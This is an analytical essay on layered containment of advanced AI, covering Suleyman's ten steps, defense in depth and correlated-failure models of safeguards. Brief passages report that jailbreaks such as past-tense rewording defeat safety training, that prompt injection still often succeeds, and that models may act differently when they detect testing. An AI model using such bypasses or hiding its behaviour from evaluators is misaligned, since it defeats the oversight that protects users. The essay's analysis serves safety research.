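# Layered containment of advanced AI: the argument for defense in depth and whether it can be tested

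## What is a layered containment program?

A layered containment program is a plan for keeping a powerful technology under society's control by using many kinds of measures at once. Engineers build safeguards into the technology, companies change how they govern themselves, governments issue licenses, carry out inspections and sign treaties, and citizens press all of them to continue. Proponents think any one of these measures would fail on its own. For artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known version is a list of ten steps in Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023).

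Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, worked at Google after it bought DeepMind, and was running the start-up Inflection AI when the book came out. He later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. The book is written in Suleyman's voice, and readers usually attribute the ten steps to him.

The "wave" of the title is a group of related technologies centered on AI and synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms. In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." They argue that this is hard because technologies spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. They call this the containment problem. In *Containment for AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Suleyman (2024) gives the example of the printing press. Europe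 had a single press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. He expects AI to spread as widely, and much faster.

Suleyman is not confident that his steps will work. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible." Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, estimate that he spends three-fourths of the book showing that containment is not possible. At the end of chapter 13, Suleyman writes that containment cannot be achieved "in our current world," but that the steps might "change the underlying conditions" enough to give it a chance. He describes them as "marginal gains," small efforts that add up to better odds, and warns that the list is not a complete map. The reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly also took the steps as a starting point.

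### The ten steps

In the book's order, and in shortened form, the steps are these:

1. Technical safety: governments and companies fund far more engineering work on preventing harm and keeping control.
2. Audits: inspectors test AI systems, partly by attacking them, to verify that the safety measures work.
3. Choke points: governments use narrow places in the supply chain, such as advanced chips, to slow development.
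4. Makers: critics of the technology join in building it, and developers put controls in from the start.
5. Businesses: companies adopt forms of ownership and governance that tie profit to a wider purpose.
6. Government: states build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, set standards and regulate.
7. Alliances: countries agree on common limits and harmonize their laws.
8. Culture: developers share their failures openly, so that others can learn from them quickly.
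9. Movements: citizens put pressure on everyone else in the list and hold them to account.
10. Coherence: the other nine measures support one another and leave no gaps.

Suleyman wants a "bulletproof off switch" on every AI system and government licenses for anyone producing the most sophisticated ones, according to the review in Publishers Weekly (2023). Choke points exist because a handful of companies dominate the markets for advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a government can slow many developers by restricting what those companies sell. Suleyman claims only that these restrictions would work for a while and in some areas.

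Other steps are looser. For technical safety, he calls for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety." Mitcham and Fuchs criticize this comparison, citing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. They think an international safety program would resemble the fight against poverty, and would be a "wicked problem" even if it were funded.

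Suleyman asks readers to picture the steps as concentric circles. The few engineers who work directly on the technology are at the center, companies and governments are further out, and the general public is near the edge. This helps show who has to act, but the list doesn't follow it strictly. Culture comes eighth, further out than treaties between nations, although Suleyman wants it to bring "real, gut-level buy-in from everyone involved in frontier technologies." The people involved are largely the engineers at the center. Coherence is hardly a circle, since it describes how the other nine steps should fit together.

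Summaries of the list differ on this last step. Mitcham and Fuchs quote the book's wording, in which containment should be "a virtuous circle" and not a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs." *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the summary of a 2023 interview by Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, instead gives the tenth step as not relying too much on delay and seeking a new, fairly stable equilibrium. The book's wording should take precedence, but the podcast's version reflects a real worry about the program, because a government that slows development will at some point run out of ways to slow it, and something else then has to keep the technology in check.

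Someone also has to make the program coherent. Suleyman concedes that people say "we" can fix the problems of technology when no functioning "we" exists, and he proposes building one, partly through popular movements. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that the European Union or the United States could lead such an effort worldwide, or that any international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

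The program would also restrict some freedom. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, Suleyman writes that limiting the spread of these technologies means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders," and admits that he isn't always sure where the right balance lies. He calls that balance the narrow path. In his account, too much openness leads to catastrophe, and too much closure leads to a dystopia of surveillance and control.

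### How the meaning of containment narrowed

During the Cold War, the American diplomat George F. Kennan used the word "containment" for a policy of keeping the Soviet Union behind its borders through hard power and economic and cultural pressure. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman keeps Kennan's idea of working on every front at once but drops the rivalry between states. He is concerned with the balance of power "between humans and their tools."

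Suleyman uses "containment" to mean a set of "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" that would limit the spread of AI where possible and deal with the consequences where not. He also rejects, as a general model, the sealed box that an engineer might picture, though he thinks that rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens do need one.

Aviation shows what success might look like on this view. Mustafa Suleyman called today's aircraft "unbelievably safe" in an Axios interview (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023) and credited a very strict licensing regime. Aircraft have spread, but they count as contained because people understand how they fail and have ways of managing the failures. This is close to the definition of a contained technology in chapter 13 of the book.

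By January 2026 Suleyman was using "containment" in a narrower sense. In a January 7 post on X, covered in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he distinguished it from alignment, the work of giving an AI system aims that match human interests. He used containment to mean setting boundaries on an AI system, restricting its agency (what it can do on its own initiative) and enforcing those limits. He put containment ahead of alignment because "you can't steer something you can't control." He wrote that alignment without enforceable limits was little more than "asking nicely."

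The narrower meaning already appears in the book. A passage quoted on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page describes "technical containment" as what happens inside a laboratory. For AI, it includes air gaps (keeping a computer off every network), sandboxes (closed environments for running software), simulations and off switches. These measures were one part of containment in 2023, but in 2026 the word referred to them alone. The post is weak evidence that Suleyman had given up on treaties or popular movements, because it was about the order in which developers should tackle two engineering problems.

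The two senses should still be kept apart because they call for different evidence. Containment in the system sense fails when an AI system gets past its limits, and engineers can test for that by trying to break those limits. Containment in the societal sense can fail even if every sandbox works. For instance, a developer in a country without licensing might release a dangerous system on purpose, and an off switch in another company's laboratory would not help. The ten-step list belongs to the societal sense, since only technical safety and the audits that check it deal mainly with limits on individual systems.

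### Defense in depth

The idea of layering protections is much older than AI. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term "defense in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. An enemy who broke through the front line would meet further defenses behind it. The NRC now uses the term for its whole approach to nuclear safety.

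The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* (2021) defines the term. The key is "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" that compensate for human and mechanical failures, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively ..." The layers include access controls, physical barriers, and emergency response, which matters only after an accident has happened.

A plant can have redundancy without independence. In a blog post on the approach, NRC (2016) explains redundancy as having more than one component for the same function, such as several pumps instead of one. Two pumps that could each cool a reactor alone are redundant, but if both run off the same power cable, they are not independent, because one fault in the cable stops them both. The definition also mentions diversity. Two pumps of different designs, for example, are less likely to share a manufacturing flaw.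 The NRC uses extra layers partly to compensate for what engineers don't know, since they may not be able to predict how an event will unfold even when they have anticipated it.

In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the NRC, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the use and definition of "defense in depth" have varied over the years. An AI plan called defense in depth may therefore not meet the NRC's definition.

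In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend defense in depth to policymakers and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They say the approach is used in fields where failure does great harm, the technology is complex and nobody can predict everything that might go wrong, and they argue that frontier AI is such a field. Their opening example is an accident with a nuclear weapon.

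On January 23, 1961, a B-52 bomber on a routine flight went into an uncontrolled spin over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and began to break up. It released two nuclear bombs, and one started its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

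Ee and colleagues take Goldsboro as a warning against relying on one layer, or even a few. One could equally call it a success for layering, since the last mechanism kept the bomb from exploding. Perhaps the most important detail for AI is that the breakup of the aircraft defeated two of the bomb's four protective mechanisms at once, so the bomb had fewer than four independent protections against this accident.

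Safety specialists often illustrate the same idea with slices of Swiss cheese, a model that goes back to the psychologist James Reason and is common in aviation. Each slice stands for a protection, and each hole for a weakness in it. Some holes come from immediate mistakes, such as a pilot misreading an instrument. Others have existed for years because of poor design or a cut in the maintenance budget. The holes open, close and move. A hazard that passes through one slice usually runs into the next, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. If the holes in each slice are independent of those in the others, every added slice makes an accident much less likely. But a single event like the breakup of the B-52 can open holes in several slices at once.

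### Which of the ten steps are barriers?

Each slice of cheese in Reason's picture is a barrier that can stop a harm by itself. Only some of the ten steps contain barriers. Technical safety does, because a working off switch or sandbox can stop a dangerous system. Government does in part. A regulator can keep a system off the market by refusing to license it, but the technical expertise that Suleyman wants governments to build helps only indirectly, by making regulators better at their job. Alliances can also provide a barrier if countries agree on limits and enforce them.

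Audits are harder to classify. An audit is a barrier if failing it blocks a release. Otherwise it gives people information that they may or may not act on. Suleyman argues for audits on the grounds that safety measures are hard to make effective if nobody can verify them. On that reasoning, auditing supports technical safety more than it serves as a separate defense.

Choke points, such as government restrictions on chip sales, may delay a dangerous system but don't make it safer, so the value of the delay depends on what engineers and regulators do with the time. Makers, businesses, culture and movements are conditions that help other measures work. A company whose legal form allows it to put safety ahead of profit still needs effective safety measures, and a popular movement still needs measures to demand. Coherence is a requirement that applies to the list as a whole.

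These kinds of measures do not combine in the same way. With barriers, it is enough for one to hold. But the failure of a supporting condition can weaken several barriers at once. If a government has no competent inspectors, for example, its audits and licenses both become much less useful. Suleyman wrote in 2024 that regulation, technical safety, new forms of ownership and new kinds of accountability are all necessary, though not sufficient. Taken strictly, this means that containment fails if any one of them fails, so each additional necessary measure makes failure more likely. The book's discussion of marginal gains suggests a looser reading, in which each step slightly improves the odds even if others fail. On either reading, the book's ten steps are not ten layers of defense in the NRC's sense.

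## Why would no single measure be enough?

Suleyman recommends so many kinds of measures because he thinks each would fail alone. He doesn't set out the argument in numbered steps, but the book and his 2024 essay support this reconstruction:

1. Powerful AI will spread widely and keep improving unless something checks it.
2. Some of the harm it could do would be catastrophic.
3. Every available measure, used alone, leaves open at least one serious route to such harm.
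4. So no single measure can contain AI.
5. Society must contain AI.
6. So society should use measures of every kind together.

Step 4 follows from step 3, but step 6 doesn't follow from steps 4 and 5 without further assumptions. Suleyman supports step 1 with the history of the car engine. He writes that Carl Benz invented the first practical automobile in 1885 and had sold only 69 cars eight years later, yet a little over a century on there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Most of the dispute is about the later steps, and step 3 combines several different claims.

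### Reliability, coverage and reach

One reason is that a single measure may fail too often. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defense in depth with a "unitary model of AI safety," the search for one extremely dependable technique. Its example is a technique with a failure probability of 0.01. If society relied on that technique on 100 separate occasions and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Lowering that chance to 1 percent would require a technique that fails only about once in 10,000 uses. According to the paper, no technique can be made arbitrarily reliable, because people write the safety code and physical devices break down.

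Nobody knows the true failure rates for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists can't yet give robust assurances that AI systems meet such thresholds. Whether a measure is reliable enough also depends on how bad a failure would be. A failure rate of one in 100 is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a safeguard against an engineered pandemic.

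A measure can also work every time and still address only some hazards. A person might misuse an AI system to plan an attack. A system might cause an accident by giving unsafe medical advice, or its operators might lose control of it. It might also do exactly what its users want and put many people out of work. A filter that blocks every request for help with weapons would not protect those workers. Bengio and colleagues found similar gaps in frontier developers' own safety policies, most of which concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, and give less attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Defense in depth itself mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and "may play less of a role" in managing systemic risks such as labor market disruption.

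In the reach version, each actor has authority only over its own domain, and the technology spreads beyond it. In a passage of the book that Rowe (2025) reproduces in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman compares the designers of the atomic bomb, who could not prevent a nuclear war, to Henry Ford, who could not prevent car crashes. AI developers lose the most authority when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. A government's authority ends at its borders. Reviewing the book for Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) argue that no nation-state should expect to contain these technologies alone. They criticize Suleyman for relying on the nation-state when his own analysis implies that containment has to be international.

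These versions call for different remedies. If a safeguard is unreliable, a second safeguard against the same hazard may help. If it leaves a hazard uncovered, a second one of the same type won't help, and society needs a safeguard against that hazard. If the actor lacks authority, even a perfect safeguard won't help until somebody with authority adopts it too. Only the reliability version is an argument for redundancy in the nuclear engineer's sense. The other two are arguments for dividing the work, so no other part makes up for one that fails.

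### Five measures on their own

Technical safety measures can fail if an attacker finds even one kind of attack that developers didn't anticipate. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them. This requires examples of the attacks, so attackers who invent new ones stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourcing initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules. This count shows how many ways there were to get past the models' safeguards, though calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts. Researchers have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

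In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show a falling success rate for these attacks, but the rate was still relatively high when attackers had ten attempts. Testing has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Sandboxing is more robust, but it stops a system from doing jobs that require it to act in the world, so developers have a reason to loosen it.

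**Company policy.** A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and other people bear much of the harm if the rival's product goes wrong. Many developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific safety measure if a specific dangerous capability appears. Bengio and colleagues cite a study showing companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that no standardized external audits check the current ones. A company can also rewrite its policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic did so in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

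**National law.** Major legislation typically takes years to draft and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Some current rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that a model becomes more capable if it uses more computing power when it answers, a technique called inference-time scaling. A model can therefore become more dangerous without crossing the legal threshold. Legislators can revise the rule, but developers will already be using the technique by then.

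**International agreement.** A treaty depends on governments to carry it out and on some way of catching those that don't. Nuclear weapons are the usual model, and Suleyman wants "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty." *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, notes that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was enforceable, to some extent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Even so, Suleyman doesn't consider nuclear weapons truly contained, given the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long list of accidents and near misses.

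**Culture.** Shared norms influence only people who already care about them. Mitcham and Fuchs compare Suleyman to the nuclear engineers around the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, who feared the weapons they had helped to create. That comparison is evidence against relying on culture alone. The engineers had the kind of concern that Suleyman hopes for, yet the world's arsenals grew until the 1980s. Their concern may have helped bring about later treaties, but in that case it worked through a measure other than culture.

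The evidence shows that each measure has failed or would probably fail in at least some important situations. This evidence is strongest for technical safeguards, because researchers can attack them repeatedly and measure the results. For treaties and culture, it rests on one or two historical analogies, including nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in ways that matter.

### From "none is enough" to "use them all"

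Even if step 3 is true of all five, it doesn't follow that the five together are enough, because they may all miss the same route to harm. For example, a criminal group might run a downloaded model on its own computers, in a country that has signed no agreement and doesn't enforce its laws. The developer can't monitor the group, foreign regulators can't inspect it, and its members don't share the norms of AI engineers. Better monitoring and stricter foreign regulation would do nothing to close that route. Suleyman accepts this point in part, writing only that the project "may prove equal to this moment."

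Even if no single measure is enough, it doesn't follow that every measure is needed. Bengio and colleagues illustrate defense in depth with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection substantially, though none is fully effective alone. But a town might control an outbreak with just vaccines and masks. Whether it also needs hand-washing depends on how much risk remains and how much people will tolerate. To show that a measure is necessary, one would have to show that every acceptable combination includes it. Suleyman's 2024 essay calls several kinds of measures necessary and argues that regulation is not enough, but it does little to show that society couldn't do without, for example, new ownership models.

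The argument that no single measure is enough can't show how much each measure contributes. One measure could remove most of the risk and another almost none, and both would still be insufficient. The argument does give a good reason to reject any plan that relies on one measure alone, such as better safety engineering. Justifying a particular combination requires evidence about which routes to harm each measure closes and which it leaves open.

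### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Step 5 raises a different problem. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman holds both that containment is not possible, because the incentives to keep developing technology are so strong, and that it "must be possible" for everyone's sake. If he is inferring that containment is possible from the need for it, the inference is bad, because people can badly need something and still be unable to have it.

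A more charitable reading takes "must" as practical, to mean that containment is out of reach under present conditions but the stakes are high enough that people should try to change those conditions. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes Suleyman as saying that without containment every other discussion of the technology is "inconsequential," and that nobody yet has a plan for it. Someone who says this is calling for a plan without claiming that it will succeed. But the practical reading also needs reasons to think that the effort has a real chance of working and won't do more harm than it prevents. The potential harm is a serious concern because Suleyman accepts that his program means censorship.

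Mitcham and Fuchs don't think Suleyman has met the first condition, and they find "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. They also ask whether his ten steps are an instance of what he calls "pessimism aversion", the tendency to look away from bad news and reason toward a hopeful conclusion. Worley's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly calls most, if not all, of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy involved. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* rates the chance of a global AI weapons convention as very slim, and suggests that perhaps only the damage from AI can be contained.

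The best reply is that partial success would still be worthwhile. Suleyman calls containment only a "first critical step", and he wants a society that can at least say no. The world has never contained nuclear weapons by his standard, but states have used them in only one war, and arsenals are well below their peak. Few people would call a similarly incomplete effort a waste if it did as much for AI.

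The charge of naivety also fits some steps better than others. Mitcham and Fuchs concede that European and American efforts to regulate AI can be read as attempts at the government and alliance steps. Since then, the European Union's AI Act has entered into force, and California and South Korea have passed AI laws. So legislation is attainable, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge in detail how the new requirements affect risk. There has been no comparable progress toward a worldwide enforcer, so the reviewers' doubts about that step stand.

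However, this reply accepts a lower standard. Under the reliability version of the argument, even a 1 percent chance of failure can be too high when the harm is catastrophic. A defender of the ten steps can't reject single measures by that standard and then defend the whole program for improving the odds a little. If small improvements count, a single measure that provides one is also worth having. The more modest claim that several partial measures are probably better than one is easier to defend, but it falls far short of showing that they would achieve containment.

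### A halt as the decisive measure

Some people who are more alarmed than Suleyman think one measure matters most. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that the most credible way to avoid human extinction is an internationally enforced halt to developing and deploying frontier AI. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

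Barnett and Scher want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Suleyman uses a similar phrase for a control on an individual AI system. Barnett and Scher don't ask governments to halt immediately, because they accept that the consensus and political will are lacking. Under their proposal, governments would track specialized chips, monitor what large computing facilities are doing and enforce restrictions if they chose to.

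Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others. In a US national project, Washington races to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than human experts, and uses it to control development elsewhere. Under a light touch, private companies continue much as they do now. In the threat-of-sabotage scenario, great powers slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects. The authors' own ratings of the risks are as follows, where "lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent:

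| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These judgments are not based on measurements. Still, if a halt worked, it would answer all three versions of the argument that no single measure is enough. Near-perfect safeguards for superintelligence would be unnecessary if none existed. Stopping development early would reduce several hazards at once, and a worldwide regime would cover developers that no single government could reach.

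The proposal itself involves several measures. To build the Off Switch, governments would need ways to verify what chips are doing, strong security to prevent theft of models and research secrets, new laws and institutions, and a shared understanding of the danger. Much of this is also on Suleyman's list. Barnett and Scher call the halt "not a complete strategy," since humanity would still have to decide how to go on. Unlike Suleyman, they treat the other measures as ways to make one barrier possible. If that barrier is never put in place, they expect the other measures to leave an unacceptable risk.

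Whether Barnett and Scher are right depends mainly on how hard it is to control AI systems that are much more capable than people. They believe that researchers don't know, even in principle, how to inspect the motives of such systems. If so, adding company policies and national licenses to weak technical safeguards won't help much, because safety would still depend on a problem that nobody has solved. If control turns out to be an ordinary engineering problem, a halt lasting decades would delay great benefits for little gain. A halt could also fail, because its enforcers would have to catch every serious violation for as long as it lasts, and that becomes harder if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

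### Resilience as the better aim

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the aim of containing advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet and regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licenses to build models, and bans on publishing model weights. They instead recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that shocks do less damage.

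Critics of nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands, think it can't be enforced for long because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it makes society brittle. If safety depends on restricting access, one leak can defeat it. With fewer developers, more products rely on the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Bengio and colleagues take no side on this policy question, but they also describe widespread reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure.

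A resilient society puts its defenses close to where harm would occur. Someone planning a biological attack with an AI system's help still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI. For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, which became safer through better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. They admit that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major shopping sites offline. They also admit that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

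Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about strategies that depend on building better defenses, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, a few successful attacks could do more damage than a resilient society could absorb. Resilience also requires cooperation from far more people and institutions than nonproliferation does, including legislators, hospitals, schools and small businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and call governments' record on it so far underwhelming.

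Their position is still closer to Suleyman's than their rejection of nonproliferation suggests. They also distrust reliance on one measure, and they object to nonproliferation mainly because it depends on a single choke point. They favor transparency, more technical expertise in government and international cooperation, all of which fit his ten steps. Suleyman also defines containment broadly enough to include dealing with the consequences of a technology that has already spread.

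The conflict is sharpest over access to powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to promote competition cautiously, including through open releases, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no single company's flaws affect everyone. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that nonproliferation might even be necessary if one were coming. Restricting open releases to prevent misuse gives up some resilience in exchange for control, and encouraging them does the reverse. A government can't fully pursue both policies, so it can't avoid the choice by using every measure together.

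## When do extra layers lower the risk, and do AI safety techniques meet the condition?

Redundant safeguards multiply down the risk when their failures are independent, meaning that one failing makes the others neither more nor less likely to fail. Suppose three such safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and any one of them can stop the same hazard. The hazard gets past one safeguard in 10 percent of cases, past two in 1 percent, and past all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. In general, n independent layers that each fail with probability p all fail with probability p^n.

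The rule appeals to people who doubt that anyone can build one extremely reliable AI safety technique. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail about once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance that all ten fail is 10 percent, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

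The blog post *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) uses the same rule to argue for stacking alignment techniques. Its printed formula mistakenly uses the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. The post concedes that independence is perhaps its weakest assumption, because a powerful enough misaligned AI might break every technique at once. Real safeguards presumably fall between perfect independence and perfect correlation, and even a small departure from independence makes a surprisingly large difference.

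### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition makes several components fail together. In the B-52 accident over Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft caused two of the bomb's safety mechanisms to fail. Components are exposed to common causes when they share the same design, hardware, installation, maintenance or surroundings.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to put such failures into the calculation. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) comes from a common cause that disables every layer at once, and the remaining failures are independent. The chance that all n layers fail is then approximately

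P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The term βp is the chance that the common cause occurs. The other term is the chance that every layer happens to fail separately.

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, and one failure in five has a common cause, then p = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The common cause contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and separate failures contribute 0.08^3, or about 0.0005. P is therefore about 2.05 percent, roughly 20 times what the multiplication rule gives. Extra layers reduce only the 0.05 percent from separate failures, so ten layers still leave a risk of about 2 percent. A single layer that failed 1 percent of the time would be safer than those ten.

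| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% | 2.00% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of AI safeguards, but they show that making layers more different can lower the risk far more than adding layers. With β at 0.2, going from three layers to ten lowers the risk from 2.05 to 2.00 percent. Keeping three layers and cutting β to 0.05 lowers it from 2.05 to 0.59 percent. The three layers are safer than the single layer that fails 1 percent of the time only if β is below about 0.09.

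The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software vendor's manual, describes it as the most basic model of its kind and notes that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. A real fault might disable only two of three layers. An NRC risk handbook also covers models with more parameters, which can represent such partial failures.

Failures can also coincide without any single event behind them, simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for software. Imagine that one AI system writes a program and another checks it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a mistake gets through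 is

P = (average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the writer and the checker tend to do badly on the same tasks and negative if they tend to do badly on different ones.

Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that each system fails on 2 percent of the easy tasks and 18 percent of the hard ones. Each system fails on 10 percent of tasks overall, so the multiplication rule predicts that both will fail on 1 percent. The actual rate is 1.64 percent, the average of 0.04 percent on the easy tasks and 3.24 percent on the hard ones. The rate can be higher than predicted even if the systems have never communicated and have no parts in common.

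The same arithmetic can work in the defender's favor. If the checker is strong exactly where the writer is weak, both fail on 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent, of every kind of task, which is less than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed in theory that software developers could get this benefit by making separate teams use different methods. So layers can help without being independent, as long as each new layer catches a good share of the cases that get past the existing ones.

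### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Software engineers who used this method assumed that people who work apart will make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs ran the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals.

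Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

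Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching can't be the whole explanation, because all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

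The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in pure mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others missed one of the cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be part of the reason. A compiler or a test run tends to catch one person's slip, such as typing the wrong variable name, while a misunderstanding common to many programmers is more likely to go undetected. If so, testing can lower a layer's failure rate while raising the share of its remaining failures that also occur in other layers. A developer who measures only how often each safeguard fails would miss this increase in β.

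Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and most of their programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, but that its reliability might be lower than the theory predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, raised a further doubt in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

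Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at writing a program to the original specification. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case screening test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

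Switching to a different vendor or language did not reliably produce different mistakes. The researchers compared pairs of programs from different agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

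Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and had each group answer by majority vote. Single programs failed 387 times per million cases on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrected a program's mistake only when the other two programs were right. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure per million cases.

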